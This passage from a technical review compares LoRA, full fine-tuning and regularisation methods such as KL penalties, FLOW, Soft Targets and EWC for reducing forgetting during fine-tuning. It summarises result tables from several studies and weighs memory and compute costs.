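In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning under an L2 penalty on weight changes. They trained text-only models on 395,000 mathematics examples. Their own method, FLOW, multiplies the loss on each example by exp(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the base model's loss on that example and τ is the median loss. This gives the most weight to examples on which the base model already has a low loss.

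Each cell gives the mathematics score followed by the average of three measures of prior ability (commonsense, general knowledge and code).

| Text-only training | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.5 / 45.1 | 26.0 / 48.9 |
| Full | 63.4 / 39.2 | 67.0 / 37.9 |
| Full + L2 penalty | 62.9 / 43.4 | 66.9 / 46.2 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 60.4 / 41.9 | 63.8 / 46.0 |
| Average of base and tuned weights | 53.3 / 44.3 | 57.0 / 47.5 |
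| FLOW | 62.6 / 44.6 | 65.6 / 47.4 |

Both models learned more of the new task with the L2 penalty than with LoRA, and kept at least as much of their earlier abilities. This is better evidence than most because the extra learning didn't come with more forgetting, though the table has only one LoRA rank. It also shows that LoRA isn't necessarily the best way to limit weight changes. The penalty worked much better here than in Lin and colleagues' medical-calculation experiments, where it barely helped at the higher learning rate, so the penalty's strength and the task must matter a lot.

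FLOW did even better on retention but scored slightly lower in mathematics. It is less suitable for correcting confident mistakes. If the median loss is 0.5 nats, a pathology slide whose correct label has a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.0001, so the model hardly trains on it. Adding FLOW to LoRA on Gemma raised the mathematics score by 1.1 points and the score for prior abilities by 2.5.

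Neither FLOW's experiments nor the main early comparison on VLMs includes a KL penalty. In that comparison, *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*, Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2024) turned small language models into VLMs with the LLaVA recipe and measured how much language ability they lost. Their "Soft Targets" method isn't a KL penalty, despite its name. It lowers the label of the correct token from 1 to 1 − α and divides α equally among all the other tokens.

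A forward KL penalty also softens the label, but it divides the remaining probability according to the base model's predictions. In the heron example, with 1% to divide, the KL penalty would give "herons" 0.7%. Soft Targets would give it about 0.00002%, the same as any other wrong token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Soft Targets therefore discourages overconfidence without giving the model any information about the base model's predictions. None of the paper's methods matches the base model's outputs.

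| Pythia-160M trained as a VLM | Image tasks | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 32.6 |
| Full | 5.3 | 24.8 |
| LoRA | 2.4 | 30.9 |
| Soft Targets | 10.6 | 29.8 |

Soft Targets learned the most and kept nearly as much language ability as LoRA. This advantage did not hold for a 410-million-parameter model trained on the image tasks in stages. After the visual-question stage, Soft Targets scored 0.2 on those questions, compared with 37.5 for LoRA and 44.2 for full fine-tuning, and it had lost more language ability than either.

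The LoRA results also depended heavily on the settings. Of six configurations on the smallest model, two learned almost nothing, and two others lost more language ability than full fine-tuning did (9.3 and 11.6 points against 7.8). The LoRA runs seem to have used the standard LLaVA learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA. The models are tiny by current standards, so the study is weak evidence of how LoRA behaves in a 7-billion-parameter VLM.

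### Adding a KL penalty to LoRA

A developer can use both LoRA and a KL penalty, since LoRA limits the form of a weight change and the penalty limits its effect on the outputs. The strongest evidence for combining them comes from Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained text-only Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline, with 1,000 examples per task.

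Ordinary LoRA at rank 32 caused a lot of forgetting. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points on six general benchmarks and ended slightly below the 1.5-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning. The researchers then added a reverse KL penalty on the fine-tuning data, with and without replay of one passage of web text per training example. The table averages results over four model sizes, five tasks and seven seeds. "Gain" is the improvement on the new task, measured by similarity to the reference answers on a scale where the models started at about 81.

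| KL weight | Forgetting | Gain | Forgetting with replay | Gain with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The lightest penalty reduced forgetting by 45% with no loss of learning, so reduced learning can't explain the improvement. It reduced forgetting by about the same proportion when added to replay. A penalty of 0.01 almost eliminated forgetting but reduced the gain on the new task by more than a quarter.

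Unlike in the experiments on financial questions, a penalty on the fine-tuning data did protect other abilities here. The weights look surprisingly small, given the earlier calculation that reverse KL with λ = 0.01 hardly restrains anything. One possible explanation is that the code sums the KL over an answer's tokens but averages the SFT loss. A weight of 0.01 would then act like 0.5 on a 50-token answer.

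Riemer and colleagues used one learning rate, 10⁻⁴, which they chose from preliminary runs on one model. A lower rate might have provided some of the same protection. The results still show that LoRA alone does not reliably prevent forgetting and that adding a KL penalty can help.

An appendix to the Janus-Pro study compares several penalties used with LoRA. Colasurdo and colleagues trained a model that handles images to draw in an anime style, using LoRA at rank 32. Alternatives to KL included penalties on the size of the LoRA update and on squared differences between the tuned and base models' scores. The reconstruction loss in the table uses no reference model. Style distance started at about 0.24, and lower is better.

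| Penalty inside LoRA | Weight change | Style distance | English perplexity | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55% | 0.155 | 13.67 | 87.9 |
| KL | 1.57% | 0.108 | 13.78 | 87.9 |
| Reconstruction loss | 1.56% | 0.148 | 13.74 | 87.6 |
| L2 on the update | 0.60% | 0.139 | 14.05 | 87.8 |
| Score matching | 1.14% | 0.216 | 13.70 | 87.6 |

The KL penalty gave the best style distance, although the weights moved as far as they did without it. On a measure of whether each picture changed in the right direction, it did no better than using no penalty. The paper describes the whole comparison as matched in update size, but only the KL, reconstruction and unpenalised runs match.

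Score matching learned the style worst, probably because it penalizes changes that don't affect the output. For example, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but score matching still penalizes it. It also weights tokens with almost no chance of being selected as heavily as likely ones.

LoRA kept the untrained abilities at about the base model's level with every penalty and with none, so there was no forgetting to prevent and the experiment can't show which penalty protects best. The results do show that a moderate KL penalty need not interfere with learning under LoRA, although a strong one did. At λ = 1, the style distance was 0.205, and most of the style had disappeared. The same increase in λ interfered much less when the task was poetry, so a weight that suits one task may be too strong for another.

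### Elastic weight consolidation

Some penalties on the weights are closely related to the KL penalty. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), like LaLoRA, penalises the squared change in each weight since the earlier task, multiplied by that weight's importance F. F is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight.

For a small weight change, the KL divergence is approximately a quadratic function of that change, with the full Fisher matrix as its coefficients. EWC keeps only the diagonal of that matrix, so it acts as a rough KL penalty. Once the developer has computed the diagonal, EWC no longer needs the old inputs. The approximation gets worse as the change grows. If a model gives "yes" a 10% probability and training raises the score for "yes" by 5, the forward KL is 2.26 nats, but the quadratic approximation gives 1.13.

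*CADRE* (Jha, Singh and Chudal, 2026) tested EWC inside LoRA on BiomedCLIP, a medical model that matches images to text and doesn't generate answers. The model learned to classify breast tissue slides, ultrasound images and chest X-rays in sequence. The paper also tested an anchor, which penalised changes in the model's image vectors on 64 training images. The CADRE method combines the anchor with a version of EWC whose weight adjusts to keep the penalty normally at 30% of the task loss. The method also smooths the labels, and the paper tests a running average of the weights.

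| BiomedCLIP, LoRA rank 8 | Average forgetting, points | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8.4 | 74.6% |
| LoRA + EWC | 8.1 | 75.6% |
| LoRA + anchor | 7.5 | 75.4% |
| CADRE | 1.1 | 77.5% |

EWC and the anchor had little effect on their own. Neither result is surprising, because the EWC run used one fixed weight and the anchor pulled the model towards the original BiomedCLIP, which had never learned the three tasks. The same problem appeared when Colasurdo and colleagues chained LoRA runs.

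CADRE forgot much less than plain LoRA, but it also learned less. I estimate from the final accuracies and the average change on earlier tasks that plain LoRA scored about 80.0% on each kind of image just after learning it, and CADRE about 77.2%. CADRE still had higher final accuracy, so learning less doesn't fully explain its advantage. But the evidence is thin, with six runs per method and about 90 test images of each kind. Jha and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in forgetting between CADRE and LoRA with EWC (p = 0.072).

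### Memory and compute

For a model with 7 billion weights, the frozen 16-bit copy used for the KL penalty takes 14 GB. This is a modest addition to the memory needed for full fine-tuning, which is typically about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, or 112 GB before counting activations. LoRA needs the 14 GB of frozen weights and very little else. In the 7-billion-parameter model of Riemer and colleagues, the adapter had 0.22% as many weights as the model, and training it would take about a quarter of a gigabyte. Switching the adapter off gives the base model, so using the KL penalty with LoRA needs no second copy.

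Most of LoRA's memory advantage over full fine-tuning would therefore remain even without the KL penalty. A developer who has enough memory for full fine-tuning usually has enough for the reference model too, and can also keep the reference model on another device.

The penalty does cost time. A rough count, in units of one forward pass, is:

| Training | Forward | Backward | Reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
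| Full | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Full + KL | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| LoRA | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| LoRA + KL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

LoRA's backward pass takes less compute because it skips the gradients of the frozen weights, but it still has to carry gradients back through every layer. Riemer and colleagues suggest that with LoRA the reference pass also adds almost no compute. That seems too optimistic, since the adapter changes the hidden vectors from the first adapted layer onwards, and the base model has to recompute everything after that layer. Colasurdo and colleagues estimate that the reference pass about doubles the forward compute.

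Separate anchor inputs take more compute, because the model being trained has to process them too. With as many anchor tokens as training tokens, the total rises to 7 units for full fine-tuning and 5 for LoRA.

If a developer trains on a series of tasks and wants to preserve what earlier tasks taught, switching off the adapter gives the wrong reference model for the KL penalty. Saving a frozen copy of the previous adapter solves this, and the copy takes only about 30 MB for a 7-billion-parameter model like the one above.

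### Which to use

LoRA is the practical choice when GPU memory is limited and a low-rank update is enough to learn the task. If the model still loses earlier abilities, a light KL penalty is worth trying. The text-only results support combining the two methods more than replacing one with the other.

Full fine-tuning makes more sense when LoRA's performance on the new task plateaus, as it may when the data mix robot movements with questions about images. Even then, the developer should tune the learning rate before adding a penalty. In the news experiment, changing the rate helped Llama far more than the penalty did. Li and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, full fine-tuning with a low rate and no penalty matched LoRA.

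Nobody seems to have published a comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning with a KL penalty at equal new-task scores for a VLM that generates text. Nobody seems to have compared them using forward KL on broad anchor inputs either, the version of the penalty with the strongest theoretical case.
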